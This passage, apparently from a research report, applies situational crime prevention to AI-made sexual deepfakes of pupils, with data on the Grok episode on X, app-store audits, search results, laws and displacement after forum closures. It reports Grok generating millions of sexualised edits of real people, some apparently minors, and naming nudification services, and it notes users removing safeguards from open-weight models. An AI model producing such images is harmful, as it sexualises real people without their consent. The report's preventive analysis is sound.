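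Le and Döring's reading follows the theory's three elements. The perpetrators had a motive and access to the technology, the victims were within reach because they belonged to the same social circle or were highly visible online, and the bystanders often hesitated to act, which Le and Döring treat as a lack of capable guardianship. The hesitation seems real, as one man who had found a folder of fakes on his brother's computer didn't know whether or how to confront him. But his brother had already made the pictures, so the man could have stopped only further images and sharing. Some bystanders did worse than nothing. Under a post by an excited perpetrator, many users asked about the software and some explained it.

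The study can't test the theory, though. It includes only cases where the abuse took place, so every case was bound to involve an offender, a target and a missing guardian. A test would need cases where a guardian was present and nothing happened, and people rarely post about those on Reddit. Le and Döring also warn that some posts may be invented, that many didn't give anyone's age and that material showing children was largely absent. In the posts that stated an age, only three perpetrators were under 14.

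Other research is also thin. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, looked for empirical studies from January 2010 to March 2024 and found 33. All of them were about using AI to detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use it.

### Six predictions

Almost any incident can be described afterwards as an unguarded opportunity, so the theories are useful here only if their predictions could prove wrong.

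| | Prediction | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of images follows how easy they are to make, even when attitudes stay the same | Tools become much harder to reach, attitudes hold steady, and as many pupils make images as before |
| 2 | Small obstacles stop a larger share of impulsive adolescents than of committed adults | The same obstacle turns away equal shares of both, or more of the adults |
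| 3 | Only some of those stopped find another route, and fewer do when it takes more searching or money | Nearly all of them switch, or as many switch to a costly substitute as to a free one |
| 4 | A prompt at the moment of decision works better than a general message given earlier | In a fair trial, a talk weeks beforehand prevents as many images as the prompt does, or more |
| 5 | Certain and quick discovery deters more than severe punishment | Heavier penalties reduce offending although the risk of discovery is unchanged, while a higher risk of discovery does not |
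| 6 | Cutting the audience reduces making as well as spreading | Sharing falls, but just as many pupils make images |

The first prediction is hard to test because ease and attitudes may change together. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* argues that accessible, anonymous tools create easy opportunities to offend, and that the material itself may lower inhibitions by making abuse seem normal. If so, easier tools would also change attitudes, and a rise in images after a new app appeared would fit both the opportunity account and the cultural one. An app's closure is a cleaner test, because attitudes are unlikely to improve within a week of it.

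### Impulse and company

The second prediction assumes that many adolescents act on a passing wish and lose interest when something gets in the way. The best-known research on this concerns what teenagers do in front of their friends. In 2005, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a computer driving game in which going further earned more but risked a crash. Some played alone and others with two people of their own age. Playing with peers made those aged 13 to 16 take many more risks but made little difference to adults of 24 and over. In a later experiment by Jason Chein, Steinberg and others, teenagers in a brain scanner also took more risks when they knew friends were watching from another room, and parts of their brains that respond to reward became more active.

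This supports the idea that a boy will do in a group what he wouldn't do alone. It doesn't quite support the prediction, because the experiments measured willingness to take a risk, not willingness to put up with a nuisance. With friends around, he might get past an age check that would have stopped him on his own, and one of them might know another app. The prediction is therefore safest for a boy who is alone and mildly curious, and weakest for a group on a dare, although a group also has more people who could object or tell someone.

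Adults with a settled sexual interest in children have a strong reason to learn new methods and can use them for years, whereas a pupil who wants one picture has to find that picture alone worth the effort of learning.

### A thousand pupils and one obstacle

An obstacle stops some people and sends others elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 pupils across many schools briefly think of making a fake nude of a classmate. The numbers below are illustrative. Only the last rate has a source, Thorn's finding that 65% of 24 makers had shared an image. The new obstacle is a check, such as requiring a verified account, that stops half of those who would otherwise have got into the tool.

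| Step | Share who go on | Without the obstacle | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a usable photograph and is still interested | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| Looks for a tool and finds one | 25% | 200 | 200 |
| Gets past its checks | 80% | 160 | 112 |
| Makes an image | 75% | 120 | 84 |
| Shows it to someone | 65% | 78 | 55 |

The obstacle blocks 80 of the 160 pupils, but 32 of them (40%) find another route, so 112 still get through, a fall of 30%. Because the later rates don't change, the numbers who make an image and who show it also fall by 30%. In general, if an obstacle blocks a share *s* of pupils and a share *d* of those blocked find another route, the net fall is *s* × (1 − *d*), here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

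The theory's supporters and critics disagree mostly about *d*. Researchers in Clarke's tradition expect it to be well below one, because looking for a substitute takes effort and gives people time to reconsider. If *d* is one in seven, as estimated in the British gas case, the obstacle in the example would cut the number of makers by 43%. Critics expect a higher *d* because a single online search can turn up a substitute. If nine in ten of those stopped found another tool, the number of makers would fall by only 5%, which a survey of ordinary size would probably not detect.

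The third prediction is that *d* depends on the substitute. A boy who loses a free app loses little if he can find another in the same store. If the next one requires a card payment, his parents may see the bill. An obstacle that covers most of the easy tools at once should therefore work better than the effects of obstructing each tool separately would suggest, because it also removes the nearest substitutes.

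If two obstacles at different steps each stopped 30% of attempts, 70% of 70%, or 49%, would still succeed, a fall of 51%. The true fall would probably be smaller, because pupils who got past the first obstacle would be more determined than average and so more likely to get past the second.

Similarly, a fall in the number of makers may not bring an equal fall in the number of images. Suppose that 100 of the 120 makers produce one image each and the other 20 produce ten each, which makes 300 images. If the 36 makers whom the obstacle removes all come from the first group, 264 images remain. The number of makers has then fallen by 30%, but the number of images by only 12%. A survey asking pupils whether they had ever made one would show the 30% fall, although many of the girls depicted would notice little change.

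### Warnings and punishment

A prompt should work better than an earlier message because it reaches a boy while he is deciding. But it reaches only pupils who use a service whose owner agrees to display it. Suppose a prompt changes the minds of 20% of those who see it, and a talk changes the minds of 5%. If only one maker in five uses a tool with a prompt, the prompt prevents 4% of images, while a talk that reaches everyone prevents 5%. The prediction could still be right, because it concerns the effect on each person who receives the message, not the total number of images prevented.

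The fifth prediction implies that a one-in-two chance of a one-day suspension will deter far more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 50-day suspension, especially if the short suspension follows within a week. Both average half a day, so someone who minded each day of suspension equally would treat them alike. Steinberg and colleagues found that teenagers aged 15 and under were more willing than older people to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. If they discount punishments the same way, a court case a year off will do little to deter them.

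A penalty also has to be known if it is to deter. *New research highlights public attitudes towards non-consensual sexual deepfakes* reports a British survey in which only 14% of respondents were aware of the current law, even though a new offence of creating such images carried up to two years in prison. The survey was not of adolescents, who may know less or more. Maras and Logie think the penalties are too light for the harm, but they also criticise the lack of certainty of punishment, saying that young people who make these images often face few consequences or none.

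One of their cases suggests how discovery could backfire. Pupils in their early teens at a Pennsylvania school set up fake TikTok accounts in their teachers' names and posted lewd and racist videos. The school suspended some of them. Two then posted an "apology" saying that it had been a joke, that the teachers had blown it out of proportion, and that they would keep their posts private from then on so that the school couldn't do anything. The videos were not fake nudes, and two pupils are weak evidence of how others would react. But if pupils respond to detection by hiding better, the number of incidents that schools hear about will fall faster than the number that occur, and a head teacher could easily mistake the drop in known incidents for an equal drop in actual ones.

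### The audience

If part of the reward is how friends react, a boy who expects no audience has less reason to make the picture, so measures that slow sharing should also lead to fewer pictures. The driving experiments fit this, since an audience was enough to change what teenagers did. Platforms and schools can also interrupt friends' reactions more easily than they can block the tool. The audience need not share the boy's motives. Döring and Le (2026), who discuss routine activity theory alongside theories of gender and objectification, cite a survey of adults in three countries in which 18% had viewed sexual deepfakes and 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share them.

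Le and Döring's threads suggest the opposite, since the perpetrators in five of the seven that they studied closely acted mainly for sexual gratification. One young man had made fakes of a woman who had rejected him, and he said that he had neither shared nor kept them, so removing the audience would have made no difference to him. Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia and also stress that motives vary. They want countries to cooperate in regulating the availability of the tools, searches for them and advertisements, and such regulation would take effect before there is any audience.

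Few of these people were schoolchildren, so the balance may well be different in a year group where boys show one another their phones at lunch. Among Thorn's makers, 27% had never shared an image. As a rough estimate, a measure that works only through the audience would not affect this group, unless some of them had hoped to share an image and lost their nerve.

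## Making image tools harder to reach and use

Making the tools harder to reach can prevent a picture from being made, even by a boy who would never have shown it to anyone. It also bears directly on the first two predictions, about ease and small obstacles. In the winter of 2025–26 the social network X made sexualised edits of other people's photographs almost effortless, then partly reversed the change a little over two weeks later. This is the closest anyone has come to an experiment on the first prediction. The second has no comparable test, because almost nobody has recorded the ages of the people an obstacle stopped.

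### Eleven places to add effort

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented. The first two columns below follow that map, and the third applies it to the question of effort.

| Technology | What it contributes | How someone could add effort |
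|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | Teach a model what bodies look like | Developers remove sexual images before training |
| Image models | Produce the picture | Developers train the model to refuse |
| Apps, sites and chatbots | Put a model behind an upload button | Operators check ages or block edits of real people |
| Distribution channels | Carry the finished image | Platforms detect and remove it |
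| Deepfake communities | Pass on advice and recommendations | Moderators close them |
| Search engines | Lead people to tools | Engines drop tools from their results |
| Advertising platforms | Show tools to people who weren't looking | Platforms refuse the advertisements |
| App stores | Offer tools as ordinary downloads | Stores reject or remove the apps |
| Developer platforms | Store models and code | Platforms ban models of real people |
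| Hosting, domain and sign-in services | Keep the sites running | Providers withdraw their service |
| Payment processors | Let operators earn money | Processors refuse the merchants |

A pupil who wants to make a sexual deepfake needs an app, site or chatbot that will make the edit, and some way of hearing about it. He has no contact with the company that hosts the site or the people who assembled the training data, so pressure on them affects him only if the tool disappears or stops making such edits. Either change also affects everyone else who uses the tool.

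### Safeguards in the models

A company that builds an image model can add obstacles at three points. It can take sexual pictures out of the training data, so that the model draws them poorly. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. Once people are using the model, it can filter both the request and the finished picture, and withhold the picture if either fails. The filters are the quickest to change, and if the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can tighten them for every user at once.

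None of these safeguards is complete. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered the training data. Deciding what the filters should block is also difficult, because people use the same models to edit holiday photos and clothing catalogues. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, argues in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that rules about "sexually explicit" content are too narrow, because putting a woman in a bikini without her consent, or removing a Muslim woman's hijab, is also abuse. A broader rule would catch more of this abuse, but it would also block more harmless edits, which paying customers would notice.

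Safeguards can also differ between products, and even between two ways of using the same product. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), researchers asked six general chatbots for a list of nudification tools, and all six refused, including xAI's Grok. But Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, describes cases where Grok's public account on X named such services in reply to users.

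### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

X and xAI belong to the same company, and Grok's account on X takes requests in public. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out how much work this saved. The tool and the photographs were already on X, and making the image also published it. This combined several steps of the crime script into one and bypassed the search engines and app stores that might have hindered users.

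Requests for Grok to undress people grew during December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in image making to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit any picture on X with one click. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold increase. X then made it somewhat harder to create these images.

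| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Image making surges after the one-click feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts the bikini picture |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits image making through Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will no longer put real people in bikinis or similar clothing, whoever asks |

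Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Conger and colleagues date the paywall to 8 January, while Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) dates it to 9 January. The dates for Indonesia and Malaysia come from LexisNexis; AI Forensics dates both blocks to 12 January and the final restriction to 15 January. The broadcaster DW quotes X as saying that this restriction covered paying users and that X would also stop all users from generating such images of real people in countries where they are illegal.

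The paywall and the January restriction applied to Grok on X. Grok's own app and website were separate, and AI Forensics found on 20 January that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

### What the estimates counted

The 4.4 million includes every image Grok's account posted, sexual or not. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to pick out pictures containing women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexual images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

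The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI classifier labelled 65% of them sexualised, which scales up to about three million. Its definition was wider, covering men and children as well as women, and counting anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, which scales up to about 23,000 for the whole period. Because that count is small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

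The Center did not collect the requests or the original photographs. Its count of three million images therefore combines edits of real women made without their consent with pictures of invented people, pictures that users requested of themselves, and edits of photographs that already showed a swimsuit. Data from AI Forensics partly fill this gap, since 95% of the requests it collected were replies to other people's posts. The evidence on age is weaker still. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and not all of these people were in revealing clothes.

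The episode shows how a very large public responded once altering pictures took almost no effort. Because none of these groups knew the users' ages, it can't show how many adolescents took part, let alone how many altered pictures of classmates.

Even that has a complication, because the one-click feature and the publicity arrived almost together. Their effects can be roughly separated by subtracting the Times total from the Center's, which leaves between 120,000 and 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December, when the feature was available but Musk had not yet posted his picture. That is at least twice the daily rate of the week before, and possibly several times it. From 31 December the rate was nearly 490,000 a day. If these figures are even approximately right, the feature raised the volume and the publicity then raised it by more. But the two totals come from separate data collections, so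 a small mismatch between them could considerably change how much of the increase is attributed to each.

Musk's picture advertised the feature and made undressing someone look like a joke, which is close to what Wortley meant by prompting and by excuses. Situational theory includes both, but as mechanisms separate from effort. It seems very unlikely that millions of people acquired a new wish to humiliate women over the New Year.

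### After the restrictions

X first introduced a paywall. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues say only that it fell significantly. AI Forensics objects that X made money from the restriction and left the capability in place. That is a fair complaint about X, but the paywall might still have deterred fourteen-year-olds more than adults, because a fourteen-year-old probably has no bank card of his own.

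Between 25 December and 1 January, 53% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire. In a second sample, from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The second sample dates from before X's announcement or the same day, so X may have tightened its filters before announcing the change. Alternatively, part of the fall may have come from a change in users, since by then only subscribers could request images.

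People also asked less often. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them between the end of December and 11 January. There were over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March. Typing a request was as easy in March as in December, but it was less likely to work. Press coverage had also died down, which may explain some of the drop, and the count doesn't show whether people gave up or went elsewhere.

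Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing such images, although it had appeared to the Institute to have stopped. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 contained an image it had made, and they were able to analyse 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised edits that a user had requested and Grok had supplied. One person checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

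The 53% and under 10% figures are shares of images showing someone in little clothing, for whatever reason. The 3% figure is the share of conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. That category is narrower and would have been smaller than 53% in December too, so the three figures should not be read as a steady decline. The only safe conclusion is that the restrictions cut the abuse heavily but did not end it.

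The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, of whom 669 appeared only once. The other 170 produced 56% of the conversations, and just nine people produced a fifth, or about 34 each in five weeks. This fits the second prediction, since obstacles would be expected to stop most users and leave a small group who persist. But there is no matching count from December, when a few heavy users may have dominated just as much, and the many people who appeared only once suggest that casual users were still getting through. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people depicted, but Fontana and colleagues' model classified people's public roles correctly only about half the time, so this figure is a poor guide to how many were ordinary people rather than celebrities.

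### App stores

Apple and Google ban nudification apps, review apps before listing them, and can remove them later. Most of the young people in Thorn's small sample of deepfake makers had used an app store, so an effective ban would make the tools harder for adolescents like them to get. Two organisations checked the stores for these apps four times in 2026.

| Month | Who looked | What they found |
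|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store |
| March | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Numerous apps, still easy to find with common search terms |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 20 apps on Google Play and 18 on the App Store |
| June | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | No results for the terms it had used in March |

The January count comes from the *TTP Report* (2026) of Campaign for Accountability, whose research arm is the Tech Transparency Project. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the press covered the report. In April, a second *TTP Report* (Campaign for Accountability, 2026) alleged that the app stores were themselves steering people to nudify apps through search results, advertisements and autocomplete suggestions. The April counts in the table come from Android Authority (2026). Of the apps in the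 April investigation, 31 were rated suitable for minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

These audits often appear with download figures of 705 million for the January apps and 483 million for the April ones. Those are lifetime totals, and an app that can undress someone may have other uses, such as swapping faces or changing outfits, so the figures are a poor measure of how many fake nudes were made. The fall from 102 apps to 38 is also uncertain, because the two investigations may not have searched in the same way.

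The March and June searches are the best comparison because the Institute used the same terms in both. In May, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. By June, the dedicated apps had become much harder to find, though it is unclear whether this was because of the coalition's pressure, the April publicity or something the companies had already planned. General photo editors without suitable safeguards remained, and the Institute warns that searching app descriptions for telltale words won't catch them.

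As far as the published research shows, nobody asked teenagers the same questions before and after this change. Doing so would be a good test of the first prediction, but it would need a large survey. If the number of makers had halved, a survey of Thorn's size would have found about 24 in the first round and 12 in the second, a difference almost small enough to be due to chance.

### Search results and advertising

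A search engine can remove a page, rank it lower or show a warning above it. In *A year on*, written for Internet Matters, Lai (2025) describes testing Google, Bing and Yahoo in November 2025 with three phrases that someone looking for a nudification tool might type. Lai switched on the broadband provider's parental controls and left the search engines' filters at a moderate setting, as a family might. One phrase produced only articles about the tools. For another, nudification sites made up eight of the ten first-page results on both Google and Bing, and all seven on Yahoo. For the third, they made up nine on Google but only two each on Bing and Yahoo. Across all the searches, 21 different sites appeared on first pages.

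If one phrase can lead to news articles and a near-synonym to a page of tools, search engines can evidently return harmless results, though those results may owe more to heavy press coverage than to any decision by the companies. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo asking them to steer users away from such tools and show warnings. In its 2026 study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found links to the tools on the first page of results from all three search engines.

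The Institute examined traffic to the ten most visited sites, which received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026 (the figures are modelled estimates). A quarter of the visits came from ordinary search results. More than half were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address, used a bookmark or otherwise arrived without a traceable link. Cleaning up search results would do little to stop these direct visitors, many of whom had presumably been before. But a pupil who has just had the idea doesn't know an address yet, so the visitors who arrive by searching probably include a large share of the newcomers. Under the second prediction, newcomers should give up easily.

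Advertising is a different problem because it reaches people who weren't looking for these tools. Patane, covering August 2025 to March 2026, found four networks of Facebook pages running advertisements for nudification services. On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, had posted more than 74,000 promotions for a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. The Institute found that pages had placed one advertisement over 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, and that it could reach British users. Meta, which owns both platforms, has a policy against promoting these apps and removed some of the advertisements.

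Display advertising brought only 2.7% of the traffic to the ten big sites, and social media only 3.6%. The ten busiest accounts that Patane examined on X got little or no response. Traffic figures may misstate the influence of advertising, however, because a boy who gets the idea from an advertisement and searches for the tool days later is counted as a search visit. No study has followed people from the advertisement to the tool, so removing every such advertisement might prevent far more or far less than 2.7% of visits.

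### Payment, hosting and age checks

In 2025 the same 47 attorneys general asked several payment companies to refuse service to the operators of these tools. Refusing service should reduce the operators' income, but it is less likely to stop a curious adolescent who wants one picture, because most of the sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed gave new users a few free images. Unless lost income forces a site to close or drop its free images, this obstacle, unlike most, falls mainly on heavy users, which is the opposite of what the second prediction requires.

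One American company, Cloudflare, delivered content for about 58% of the 181 sites in the Institute's survey, and a second company served another 16%. Shared contact details and hosting addresses showed that the same operators ran many of the sites. Decisions by a few providers could therefore disrupt much of the market. The Institute cautions that operators can move quickly to another provider, so action by one company alone would have little lasting effect. It found no sign that the providers knew what some of their customers were doing.

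Age checks are the control that most clearly separates adolescents from adults, and Britain should be the place to study them, because sites that host pornography there have had to carry out robust checks since 25 July 2025. On 1 April 2026 the Institute could reach 163 of its 181 sites from Britain. Two verified that the user was over 18, 61 asked the user to click "yes", and 100 did neither. Lai had found no checks on any of the 21 sites the previous November, the month Ofcom fined one operator £50,000 over its age checks.

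The law has not yet been a test of whether age checks work, because hardly any site has installed one. Clicking a box that says "yes, I am 18" takes a second and leaves no trace, so the box adds almost no effort or risk. A sensible version of situational crime prevention would predict that it makes no difference.

### Laws aimed at the tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares an image. Fewer require companies to make the tools harder to get or use, and those companies are, at least in principle, easier to find than thousands of anonymous teenagers.

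Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies. The California and New York laws concern platforms that carry the images, and the other three concern the tools. Tennessee makes it an offence to produce, distribute or possess technology designed to make such material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that someone has used for this purpose, if the provider had no reasonable safeguards. Texas exempts at least some providers of publicly available AI software.

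The difference between "designed for" and "used for" matters a great deal for Grok. xAI could say that it designed a general image editor, which might put it outside Tennessee's law, but it would have to defend its safeguards in Arkansas. A sixth state, Minnesota, passed a broader law in May 2026, too late to be included in the count of 63. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it, whatever the service was designed to do. Ding and colleagues note that the law does not cover the underlying models.

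The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove reported images. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett criticise the Act for not criminalising the creation of these images and for leaving toolmakers' duties unclear. They contrast it with laws in Britain, South Korea and Australia, where creation is a crime.

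Britain has gone further by targeting suppliers. Besides the offence covering models optimised to make child sexual abuse material, the Crime and Policing Act criminalises providing nudification tools. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but some parts may take effect later. In 2025, Parliament made it an offence to create intimate images of adults without consent, but that offence took effect only on 6 February 2026. Anyone comparing British figures from before and after the new Act will need the date the tool offence took effect. App stores also remain largely outside the Online Safety Act's main duties, although the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants ministers to bring them in.

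The Grok episode exposed a gap in the European Union's rules. X falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but AI Forensics pointed out in January 2026 that the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and apps. The AI Act required companies to label synthetic content but did not govern what their models produced. EU lawmakers have since moved to add nudification systems to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. Unlike a victim's complaint, such a ban would apply before anyone had used a service to harm a particular person.

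The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would restrict access to nudification tools through new legislation. Later that year, one provider withdrew its services from the country after eSafety, the online safety regulator, warned it under existing rules.

All these laws depend on finding a company that will respond. That was possible with X, which has offices and advertisers and wants Apple to list its apps. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store. Many nudification sites are harder to reach. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it surveyed, and none was registered in a country with transparent ownership rules. A ban would probably change the behaviour of general image services, app stores and search engines first, and affect the dedicated sites mainly through them.

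### What open-weight models leave in place

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and no company sees their requests. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 public variants of such models that imitate particular real people, and most of these variants are sexual. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes users on one anonymous forum sharing guides and models in a semi-organised way, and says that restrictions on platforms and payments barely affect them. On this view, the controls above cannot reduce the abuse that people create on their own computers.

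The usual reply is that few adolescents run a model at home, because it takes a suitable computer and some patience, and the makers in Thorn's survey mostly described app stores, social media and search engines. This is plausible but unproven, since the survey had only 24 makers and did not ask whether any of them had run a model at home. The reply also fits the second prediction.

However, pupils can depend on open-weight models without running one themselves. Operators can build simple websites on these models, and nobody knows how many do because the sites seldom disclose what they use. If one site closes, the next operator can start with the same free model. The floor on access therefore also includes whatever strangers build with the models, and it stays low for adolescents only as long as app stores, search engines and regulators keep finding the new sites. One pupil with the skill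 and inclination to run a model is also enough to make images for others at a school. On the forum the Institute studied, 43% of the posts it collected from one board were requests for somebody else to make the picture.

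## Whether users move to other tools when one is closed

When a tool closes, its users can give up, wait or find something else. The third prediction is that only some will find something else, and that fewer will if it takes more searching or money. The closures of sexual deepfake forums and sites since 2018 provide some evidence for testing this, though nearly all of it concerns adults.

### Displacement and its opposite

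In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five ways offenders might respond to a blocked opportunity. They could change the time, place, method, target or type of crime. Later writers added a sixth possibility, that a new offender replaces one who has stopped.

| What changes | What it could mean after a nudification tool closes |
|---|---|
| Place | The boy uses another site or app |
| Time | He waits until the tool comes back |
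| Method | He pastes a girl's face onto a nude picture by hand |
| Target | He settles for a fake of a celebrity that somebody else has made |
| Offence | He spreads a sexual rumour about the girl instead |
| Offender | A pupil who still has a working tool makes the image |

Some of these outcomes do less harm than others. A clumsily pasted-together image will probably convince fewer people than an AI-generated one, but a researcher counting incidents would give them equal weight.

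A prevention measure can also reduce offending beyond its target, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd gave two reasons for it in 1994. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or they may decide that offending has become too much trouble. For example, a user who reads that a city has sued one nudification site might stop using all of them.

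### Measuring how much moves

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, two British crime scientists, published the usual measure in 2003 and called it the weighted displacement quotient. It needs counts of offences before and after the measure in three areas: the treated area (A), a neighbouring area where offenders would probably go (B), and a control area that the measure doesn't affect (C). The quotient is the change in the neighbour relative to the control, divided by the change in the treated area relative to the same control:

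quotient = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (A after ÷ C after − A before ÷ C before)

Suppose offences fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 110 in the neighbouring area and stay at 100 in the control area. The numerator is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10 and the denominator is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, so the quotient is −0.25. The measure prevented 40 offences in the treated area, but ten reappeared next door, so a quarter of the gain was lost. A quotient of −1 means that the whole gain was lost to displacement, and one below −1 means that the measure made things worse overall. A positive quotient means that the neighbouring area improved too.

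The result depends heavily on the control. If the control count had risen from 100 to 120, with the other counts in the example unchanged, the neighbour's rise to 110 would have been slower than the general trend. The quotient would then be +0.17, and the same ten extra offences next door would count as a small diffusion of benefits. AI sexual imagery has been growing quickly, so a researcher who finds more of it on a second site after a first one closes learns little without a control.

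In the earlier example of a thousand pupils, a share *d* of those blocked found another route. If every pupil made the same number of images, and researchers could watch every place the pupils might go, the quotient would be −*d*.

### What happened offline

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures in 2009. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Only 13 of the studies allowed them to compare the spillover into nearby areas with the main effect. Where crime had moved in those studies, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. A 2019 review of 65 studies of hot-spots policing, by Anthony Braga and colleagues, found that benefits were more likely than crime to spread to nearby streets.

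This is a good record, but most of it concerns offenders who would have had to travel. Researchers have a fair idea of where burglars from a treated estate might go, because they can look at the surrounding streets, but there is no equivalent surrounding area online.

*Crime as Opportunity*, the 1976 Home Office report, contains a closer parallel. West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars. Closing one deepfake tool while others stay open looks much more like the British policy.

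### Reddit's ban in 2018

According to Ding and colleagues, the first large deepfake forum was on Reddit and had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned it in February 2018, and Twitter and Discord removed similar communities at about the same time. Eight days after the ban, a replacement called MrDeepFakes opened as an independent site.

Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, counted posts on both forums. From January 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the number on Reddit in January 2018. If Reddit is the treated area and the new forum is the only neighbouring area, with no control area, the displacement quotient is roughly −0.1.

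The estimated fall in activity is very rough. January 2018 was the peak of the Reddit forum's two-month life, just after journalists had made it famous, so activity might have dropped even without the closure. The count also leaves out private chat groups and the video section of the new site. On the other hand, the Reddit archive is incomplete, so the true fall may have been larger.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* that MrDeepFakes grew quickly from 2021. By November 2023 it held about 43,000 videos, uploaded by only 1,880 users and watched more than 1.5 billion times. Google searches for sexual deepfakes rose over the same period, so much of this audience probably did not come from Reddit. Reddit's ban seems to have reduced activity for two or three years, but it also led some members to build a site that later served a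 much larger public.

### The successor closes in 2025

MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025. Its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites, two of which they left unnamed. For each section that hosted sexual deepfakes, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's ordinary pornography sections. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section until 28 April 2025, the day of the House vote. The gap between the two over the next 23 weeks is their estimate of the combined effect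 of the Act and the closure.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737 | The rise began in mid-March, before the vote |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | Posts dipped slightly until mid-June, then climbed |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No clear difference from other sections |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No clear difference from other sections |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | The whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April |

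Website A also gained about 111 contributors a week who hadn't posted there in the previous two months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly shifted activity to other platforms and did not reduce it.

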